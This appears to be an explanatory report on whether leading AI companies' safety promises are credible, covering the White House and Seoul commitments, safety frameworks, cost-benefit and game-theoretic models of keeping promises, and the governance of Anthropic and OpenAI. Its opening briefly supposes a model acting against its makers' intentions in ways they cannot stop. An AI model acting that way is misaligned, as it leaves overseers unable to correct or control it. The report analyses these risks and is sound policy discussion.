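# Can the safety promises of a few leading AI companies be believed?

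## What have the leading AI companies promised, and what would make a promise credible?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Since 2023 most of them have made safety promises, which are public statements that they will or will not do something to limit the risks of their models. These promises concern severe risks, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon, automates attacks on computer networks, or acts against its makers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. No American law required any of this when the companies made their first promises. The companies also compete for customers, staff and technical lead, and keeping a promise can seriously weaken a company's position against its rivals. A promise is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it even when doing so puts the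 company at a disadvantage.

### The companies

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models that run ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. SpaceXAI, called xAI until it merged with the rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse Spark, which The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) lists among the new models of September 2026. In China, Alibaba makes Qwen, Moonshot makes Kimi, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes GLM, and DeepSeek sells models under its own name. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. All of these models write text and code, and the stronger ones carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The leading models have similar scores. In the August 2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns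 SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had 63 points, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 61, and Kimi K3 was just behind.

### What they have promised

The most common promise is to test a model before release and publish the results. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new public release, covering the safety tests and the model's limitations.

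The same list includes a promise about the security of model weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The companies promised to limit access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats.

Other promises tie safeguards to what a model can do. They are the core of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards it applies when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes OpenAI's framework. If a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI rates it "High" and must have safeguards in place before release. If a model could enable an expert to develop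 a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI rates it "Critical" and must have safeguards in place during development.

A pause commitment goes further. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the company undertook to stop scaling up its models, or to delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. (Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of this promise in February 2026.)

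Some promises limit what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic does not allow the use of Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades developers twice a year, reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to lift those limits. But the index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

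Finally, a company can promise to let outsiders examine it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, the company must seek an outside review once it has concluded that a model can automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically, and has also cut so much from the public version of its risk report that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. It must then give the report, almost uncut, to at least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic, and ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to guard its public mission, can ask for a review at other times.

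### From the White House to Seoul

The sequence began on July 21, 2023, when the Biden administration announced that seven companies had accepted eight voluntary commitments. In a story PBS ran that day as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), the Associated Press noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The companies said the commitments would last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

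A week later, on September 19, Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). METR had introduced the idea earlier that year. Anthropic modeled the policy's layout on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, with stricter rules for storing and releasing more dangerous models. The company itself pointed out a weakness in the analogy: biologists know which pathogens belong in the top category, but nobody had yet built the models that the higher AI levels were for. Anthropic therefore wrote rules only for its current models and the next level up, and promised to write the rest in time. OpenAI adopted its own framework before the end of the year.

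The broadest promise came at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains the strongest commitment, which was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, welcomed the promise and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

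Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Nine of them had set conditions for holding back a release, and eight had set conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, lists six signatories with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu; IBM and Samsung had published something of a different kind. Little had changed by July 2026. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded that month, the five American ones had frameworks, and the institute was still urging Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai to publish full ones.

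The leading AI companies are still making new pledges. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development in December 2026, after an invitation from King Charles III. Outsiders need a way to tell which promises will bind the companies, a problem economists were working on long before there were AI companies.

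### Cheap talk, costly signals and commitment devices

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or go back on without penalty. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard account of it in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). In their model, a speaker knows something that a listener needs to know and sends a message about it, and the listener then acts on the message. The more their interests differ, the vaguer a message must be to be believable, and past a certain point the listener can learn nothing from any message.

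Cheap talk can be honest, and sometimes you can rely on it. If a friend texts you the name of the café where she is waiting, you can believe her because she wants you to find her. If a used-car dealer tells you the engine is sound, you learn almost nothing, because he would say that about any engine. A chief executive's remark that safety comes first is closer to the dealer's claim, because careful and careless companies alike would make it. Crawford and Sobel were writing about facts the speaker already knows. A promise is harder to judge because it concerns future conduct, and a speaker who means it today may want something else next year.

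A costly signal partly solves this problem. Michael Spence argued in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) that education can help employers identify able applicants when they can't observe ability and every applicant claims to have it. This works even if education teaches nothing useful, provided it is hard enough for less able applicants that they don't find it worth getting. A manufacturer's guarantee works in the same way. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a five-year guarantee lets a maker charge $100 more for a washing machine. Repairs under the guarantee cost the maker of sturdy machines $20 per machine and the maker of shoddy ones $200. The first maker gains $80 on each machine and the second loses $100, so a buyer who sees a guarantee has reason to think the machine is sturdy.

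An action makes a company's safety promise more credible if it would hurt a careless company more than a careful one. An AI company that spends $50 million on advertisements about safety has spent real money, but a careless rival could do the same and get the same benefit. Letting in outside examiners, with the right to publish what they find, is a better signal because it does little harm to a company whose practice matches its claims and a great deal to one whose practice doesn't.

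Even a company that sends a sincere signal can later change its mind. A commitment device, such as a contract, a law or a change in who controls the company, is meant to prevent that or penalize it. The classic source is Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a book about bargaining and nuclear deterrence. Its central observation is that people can gain by giving up options. A guest who hands over her car keys at the start of a party makes her promise not to drink and drive believable by giving up the option of driving. Schelling thought companies benefit from being open to lawsuits for the same reason, because a company that nobody can sue has trouble finding anyone to rely on its word. A commitment works only if the other side can see it and the company cannot quietly undo it.

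By these definitions, the White House and Seoul commitments were cheap talk, or very close to it, when the companies signed them, because they set no penalty and created no body to check compliance. They still deserve attention because cheap talk can later become binding. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, so those that had only volunteered one now have a legal duty to follow it.

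### A simple test

How expensive does a broken promise have to be? Gary Becker, in "Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach" (1968), treated a would-be offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty, discounted by the chance of escaping it. The same arithmetic suits a company that has promised something and now finds it inconvenient. Call the cost of keeping the promise C, the loss if a breach comes to light L, and the chance that it does come to light p. A purely self-interested company keeps its promise when

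p × L > C

In an invented example, a company has promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready, and the delay would cost it $600 million in lost sales. If it releases the model anyway and the public finds out, it will lose $1 billion in fines, customers and staff. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss from breaking the promise is $300 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company breaks it. Above a 60% chance, the expected loss is more than $600 million, so the company waits.

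With the same figures, neither inspection nor punishment is enough alone. If exposure cost only $500 million, the company would break its promise even if detection were certain. If exposure cost $10 billion but the chance of detection was 5%, the expected loss would also be $500 million, and the company would still break its promise.

Suppose the company can also avoid a breach by publishing a new version of its policy without the awkward clause, and that the resulting week of bad press and some unhappy employees would cost it perhaps $200 million. Rewriting the policy is now cheaper than either keeping the promise or breaking it, however good the inspectors are.

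Four questions apply to any of the promises above. Is it precise? Can outsiders tell whether the company keeps it? What does the company lose by breaking it? Can the company rewrite it alone?

A credible promise has to be precise enough for people to tell when a company has broken it. At Seoul, the companies agreed to stop at thresholds that each company would define for itself. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" certain risks before a release, and reasonable people could disagree about what is sufficient. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of release. If it means the day of release, a company whose new model only equalled its rivals' best would not have to report on it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*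 (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover only what the companies promised to do, not whether they did it.

Less specific promises may well be better engineering in a field where the best tests change every few months, but they are harder for outsiders to check. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. On the page that tracks the policy, it said that the delay had produced better tests and that it was lengthening the interval to six months. Anthropic has since dropped detailed lists of future safeguards as too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

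**Can outsiders observe it?** Anyone can see whether a company published a safety report, but hardly anyone can see who has access to the weights, or what the company is training and using internally before release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed. The average for weight security was only 17%, which may reflect poor security or just a lack of disclosure. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them. The companies may have tested the others in private, but an outsider can't tell. In the formula, a breach that nobody can distinguish from compliance has a p near zero.

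A promise's credibility depends partly on the consequences of breaking it. Breaking a voluntary commitment damages a company's reputation, and how much that matters depends on who notices and whether they have an alternative. A use restriction written into a customer's contract is firmer, since the customer can sue. A framework that the law requires a company to follow is firmer still, if the fine is large enough to matter to a company of that size.

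A company can mostly rewrite its promises alone. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained why in public. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company has to agree, and Anthropic need not publish the new text before the day it takes effect. Revisions have both tightened and loosened the policy. One in April 2026 gave the trust the power to demand outside review. Another, in May 2025, narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic justified by saying the models in question did not warrant that protection.

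A company can have good reasons to revise a safety promise. Anthropic described its approach in 2023 as "building the airplane while flying it", and a company still bound to the tests of 2023 would now be running useless ones. But outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a convenient one, particularly when the company that benefits is also the one that decides. Anthropic publishes the old versions alongside the new, which helps readers notice a change but gives them no power to stop it.

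### What the test leaves out

The formula assumes a company that cares only about money, and no company is quite like that. Some founders and many employees of these companies believe the technology could kill a great many people, which gives them reasons to keep a safety promise even if no one would detect a breach. In the formula, this conviction acts like a lower C, because the delay still costs $600 million but the people deciding get something they value in return. However, outsiders cannot measure conviction, and the people who hold it can be overruled or lose their jobs. Conviction can also give an executive a principled reason to skip the pause, if he sincerely thinks the world is safer with his company in front.

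The test also treats the decision as a single event, but the companies deal with the same governments, customers and engineers year after year. A company that cheats once may find that nobody accepts its word the next time. The value of all those future dealings belongs in L, and could make it much larger than any fine. Concern for future business is why most commercial promises hold without anyone going to court, but it depends on the company expecting to need its good name later. A developer that believes the next two years will permanently settle who leads the industry has much less reason to worry about its reputation after that.

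## What do the companies gain or lose by keeping their promises?

Holding back a new model for three months could now cost a leading AI company billions of dollars. In a securities filing on November 2, 2026, shortly before its first sale of shares to the public, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. That was about 47% more than in the previous quarter, and up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. If another 47% increase depended entirely on a new model, holding it back would cost Anthropic about $8 billion in one quarter. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the older models would keep selling and might win some new customers, but even 25% of that amount is $2 billion.

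### Why holding back is expensive

AI customers switch quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, but growth has slowed since then. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to users disliking several versions of Claude Opus and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, a company can lose a lot of business by falling slightly behind for a few months.

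Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to its November filing. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand in October. The flotation on November 19 raised $81.3 billion and a private sale of shares another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Together these sums would cover a little over a quarter of the commitments, and the rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors. Schelling's point about giving up options applies here in reverse, because Anthropic gave up the option of slowing down cheaply when it signed these contracts, and so tied itself to growth more firmly than it ever tied itself to a pause.

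OpenAI faces similar pressure. Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026) reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in late March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion two months later. Those valuations make sense only if both companies keep growing fast. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out. But Google also has a profitable advertising business that could sustain it through a bad year in AI, so it could withstand a delay more easily than the other two. It may not want one, because the advertising depends on people searching with Google instead of asking a rival's chatbot.

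A flotation adds a share price that everybody can watch. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Its seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, or about $20 billion apiece at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. That weakens their personal motive for growth but doesn't remove it, because each would still keep about $4 billion and would presumably rather give away $32 billion than $16 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes friction between staff hoping to do well from the flotation and effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that has long worried about AI.

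Over the weekend of September 12, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause in AI development, after a series of hacking incidents and startling demonstrations of what new models could do. Global markets dipped on the Monday. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) attributes the dip to investors wondering what would happen to economies that had few other reliable sources of growth that year. One day's trading is thin evidence, since markets fall for many reasons. Still, investors sold even though the proposal was for a joint pause, which should hurt each company less than pausing alone because none would lose customers to a rival. The dip also spread well beyond the AI companies, so a government that backed a pause would have to answer to people whose savings had shrunk.

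The executives have their own reasons to keep going. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He does want companies to hold development to a speed that safety work can match. As Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will see a delay as a risk of permanently losing its place in the industry, which would be a much larger loss than a quarter's sales.

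AI companies can reasonably worry about competition from China. Chinese startups make most of the best open models, and Olson reports that few people expect China to join a voluntary pause. But careless companies can cite China too, so citing it doesn't show that a company takes safety seriously. The worry also applies to only some of the promises. It might justify refusing to stop for a year, but it doesn't explain a missing safety report or a skipped test, which would take days or weeks to fix.

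### Why breaking a promise is expensive too

Business customers want software they can rely on. Axios credited Anthropic's lead in June largely to its early focus on selling to companies, and *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) lists Pfizer, United Airlines and the insurer AIG among its customers. An insurer that uses Claude to help decide whom to cover has good reason to care whether the model invents facts, and an AI company that tests carelessly may lose the contract. AI companies therefore have a strong incentive to prevent faults that customers notice, but a weak one to prevent most of the dangers that the safety promises are about. AIG gains nothing directly when Claude refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, and a drug company may even lose if the same filter hinders its own biologists.

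Safety promises also help with hiring. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. His account is plausible because good researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. But Amodei has an interest in telling it, and the effect will weaken if AI takes over more of those researchers' work.

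A serious accident at one company could bring new rules for all of them. The September statement followed hacking incidents, including one at OpenAI that involved the AI platform Hugging Face, so fear of new rules already moves companies to act. But each company also benefits when its rivals are careful, and would prefer to leave the expensive work to them. Companies don't always fear new rules, either. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere in proposing regulation that September, but added that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, has called the push for oversight an attempt at "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to suit the companies they govern. A slowdown could preserve the leaders' advantage, so a company's support for one doesn't prove that it would make a sacrifice.

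Legal penalties are still small next to these sums. California's Senate Bill 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes during the third quarter.

The remaining reason to keep a promise is conviction. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it offered Amodei the job or a merger with Anthropic. He turned down both. Dubach thinks Amodei could not have made a greater sacrifice to show his sincerity. He certainly gave up a lot, but an ambitious founder with no interest in safety might also have preferred his own growing company to a rival in the middle of a boardroom fight. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, a claim outsiders can at least check case by case.

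### When the damage falls on other people

Even a company that weighed its own gains and losses perfectly would be less careful than the public wants. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer complains, asks for a refund and perhaps leaves, so the company bears some of the harm. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will never have been the company's customers. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

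Suppose a delay costs a company D and lowers the chance of a disaster by r. The disaster would do total harm H, and the company would bear a share s of it. Looking only at its own money, the company waits when

r × s × H > D

If the public bore the cost of the delay, it would want the company to wait when r × H > D. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay costs $8 billion and cuts the chance of an epidemic that would do $10 trillion in damage by half a percentage point. The delay is then worth $50 billion to the world. But the company can't lose more than it has. If it is worth $1.5 trillion, the most it can expect to save by waiting is half a percent of that, or $7.5 billion. That is less than the delay costs, so the company goes ahead with the release, even though the accident would wipe it out and even if the courts worked perfectly.

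Delay can also hurt outsiders, such as patients who get a new medicine later. In this example, waiting would still be worthwhile if users lost another $20 billion in benefits. If the risk were much smaller, it would not be, and the public might want the company to move faster than it does. The incentives encourage too much caution in some cases and too little in others. They encourage too little for the worst disasters, because the company's losses are limited however great the harm.

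### Does the need for capital turn every company into a profit maximiser?

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that the cost of building frontier models would override developers' good intentions. Brittney Gallagher revived the argument this year in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. According to this argument, only large investors and the technology companies that own data centres can pay for training, and they have to justify the enormous expense to their own shareholders. They won't put billions into a model that the developer might shelve for reasons of conscience when they could fund a less scrupulous rival. A developer that really would shelve its models therefore runs short of computers and falls behind, and only developers that behave like profit maximisers, whatever they believe, stay at the frontier.

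A founder who wants to influence the industry needs to stay at the frontier, which takes money, so he can honestly regard each commercial decision as a contribution to safety. Hermle and Leicht expected safety frameworks and unusual corporate structures to last only as long as they didn't get in the way of business. They expected technical safety research to last longer, because a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product.

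Amodei believes competition can also raise safety standards. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company builds good models carefully and publishes its safety methods, which others can copy. Its practices attract staff and customers, and rivals adopt the same practices to win them back. Its published analyses of risk also help the public oversee all the companies. Amodei doesn't deny that competition also lowers standards, but he thinks the upward pressure is strong enough to counter this. He admits that this pressure is stronger when the careful company is in the lead, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

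If Hermle and Leicht are right, we should expect even careful companies to drop the promises that hurt them most to keep. That has happened so far. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created heavy pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz also finds no willingness in the prospectus to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

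Investors have been more tolerant than the argument suggests. They bought more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares although the prospectus warned that their votes would generally change nothing, and although the directors are legally required to weigh more than profit. Perhaps the buyers cared about safety. More likely they expected the company to keep growing and saw no need for votes. Hermle and Leicht could easily explain that. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Hermle and Leicht would find it harder to explain Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have kept the Pentagon contract.

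In a Race to the Top, good practices should spread from the first company to adopt them. OpenAI published a safety framework within months of Anthropic's, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had one. Amodei would predict this, but Dubach points out that the companies all faced similar pressure from regulators and might have written similar documents anyway. The typical framework also scores about half as high as Anthropic's, which suggests that the later frameworks resemble it more in layout than in substance.

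Embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company with access like an employee's, might be a better test. Anthropic unilaterally committed to them this autumn, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since recommended similar steps to the whole industry. It's too early to say whether rivals will give their evaluators the same access, and if they do, the White House will deserve some of the credit.

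Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices and AI capabilities spread. By May 2026 he thought capabilities were spreading faster, and the evidence since then mostly supports him. In August the leading models, one of them Chinese, were nearly equal in capability, but Chinese developers had published safety results for very few of their models.

The evidence suggests that a Race to the Top works for practices that cost little to copy, such as publishing a framework or a research method. When a promise might mean giving up months of sales, Hermle and Leicht have better described how companies behave, including the company that started the race. Imitation can also lower standards. Gallagher expects the rest of the industry to follow Anthropic in weakening its commitments, and the theory that rivals imitate the leader gives no reason to think they will copy only its better decisions.

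### Can ownership hold a company to its word?

If the problem is that investors want growth, one remedy is to give control to people who don't profit from growth. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This structure lets directors sacrifice some profit but does little to make them do so. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form does not make directors answerable to the public.

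To fill that gap the company set up the trust. The idea, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it, was to add a special class of shares that carried power over the board. There are now five classes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the flotation, sets out what each can do:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
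|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other shareholders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
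| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The trust has seats for five trustees, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October there were four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

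These trustees choose four of the seven directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide what to build and release. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a release was reckless, they could advise against it. If nobody listened, they could replace directors, and the new directors would then have to overrule or dismiss Amodei. That might work for a slow change of direction, but it is a clumsy way to stop a launch that is only days away. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier adds that he has seen no explicit rule that release decisions must go to the board.

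The trust's majority has also been shaky in practice. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees gained a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause two months earlier. In May one of the trust's appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a writer who posts as loops (2026). The vacancy left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

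In the trust's original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The designers called this a failsafe. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it a "kill switch" and think it makes sense for investors. Their title refers to the ice-cream maker whose independent board, set up to protect its social mission, spent years fighting its owner, Unilever. An investor who puts billions into a company with such guardians will want a way to remove them. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raised a further worry, that the company and its long-standing stockholders had the right to enforce the trust agreement and might use that right to undermine the trust. The agreement was still unpublished in early October.

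The flotation shifted power towards the founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The trust's share has no end date, but the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained involved for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which makes a hostile takeover slower and harder. For now, Anthropic is also using an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to seat its president, Dario Amodei's sister Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

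These arrangements protect Anthropic quite well against an outsider who buys shares and demands that it cut its safety work. They protect the public much less well against the founders, who can still overrule the trust if enough of their staff agree. How reassuring that is depends mostly on what you think of the seven founders. The arrangements also do not reduce the commercial pressure, because the $895 billion in commitments binds the company whoever holds the votes. Amazon and Google have negligible voting power, but Amazon supplies much of the computing power that Anthropic depends on.

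OpenAI gives its overseers more direct power than Anthropic does. In October 2025 it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has set out these powers in an agreement with California's attorney general, so it has to persuade at least one outsider before it can weaken them.

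Even so, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, and the committee has to step in to reverse that decision. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to control. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

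The foundation's own wealth creates a subtler conflict of interest. At the March valuation its stake was worth about $220 billion, so a decision that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $22 billion that it could have spent on charity. A director could approve a risky release to protect that charitable spending. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, since their trust has a vote but no financial stake in the company.

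The agreement may not last in its present form either. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it harder to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify it.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over AI safety, so this wasn't a test of a safety promise. But it did show that legal power gives a board little control over a company whose engineers are ready to leave. Anthropic's trustees would face the same difficulty if they ever tried to remove a popular chief executive.

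Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have no such guardians. Google DeepMind is part of an ordinary public company, and Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control their companies through special voting shares of the kind Anthropic's founders have now adopted. A controlling owner can ignore impatient shareholders, so nobody could easily stop either man from holding back a model, or make him do it. Gallagher describes broken or weakened commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI alike, so having a guardian has not been enough to keep a company to its word. Anthropic and OpenAI do have a handful of people with the legal right to object, and at Anthropic those people have no financial stake in the outcome. At the other companies, a safety promise depends on whether the owner means it or someone outside can enforce it.

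## When does rivalry make companies race, and when can they hold back?

A company's rivals also affect whether it keeps its safety promises. An owner may sincerely want three more months to test an AI system and still release it now because a competitor is about to release one. Researchers who model this problem look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own choice. In some models companies act recklessly in every equilibrium, while in others they can also settle on caution, provided each can see what the other is doing.

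### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random ability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

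A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum ability, μ, is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The price is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain and the price are equal:

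s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the answer is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Adding teams lowers s, the level of safety they choose, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to fear from making its own victory dangerous.

The other two cases have longer formulas. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
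|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing the teams' abilities is dangerous here because it helps teams decide when to gamble. A team that learns it is weak cuts its safety, since it would almost certainly lose if it were careful. When all abilities are public, the ablest team always wins, but only by cutting its safety until the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level then equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. Two evenly matched leaders therefore take almost no precautions, which is worrying because the AI industry's best models have nearly equal scores.

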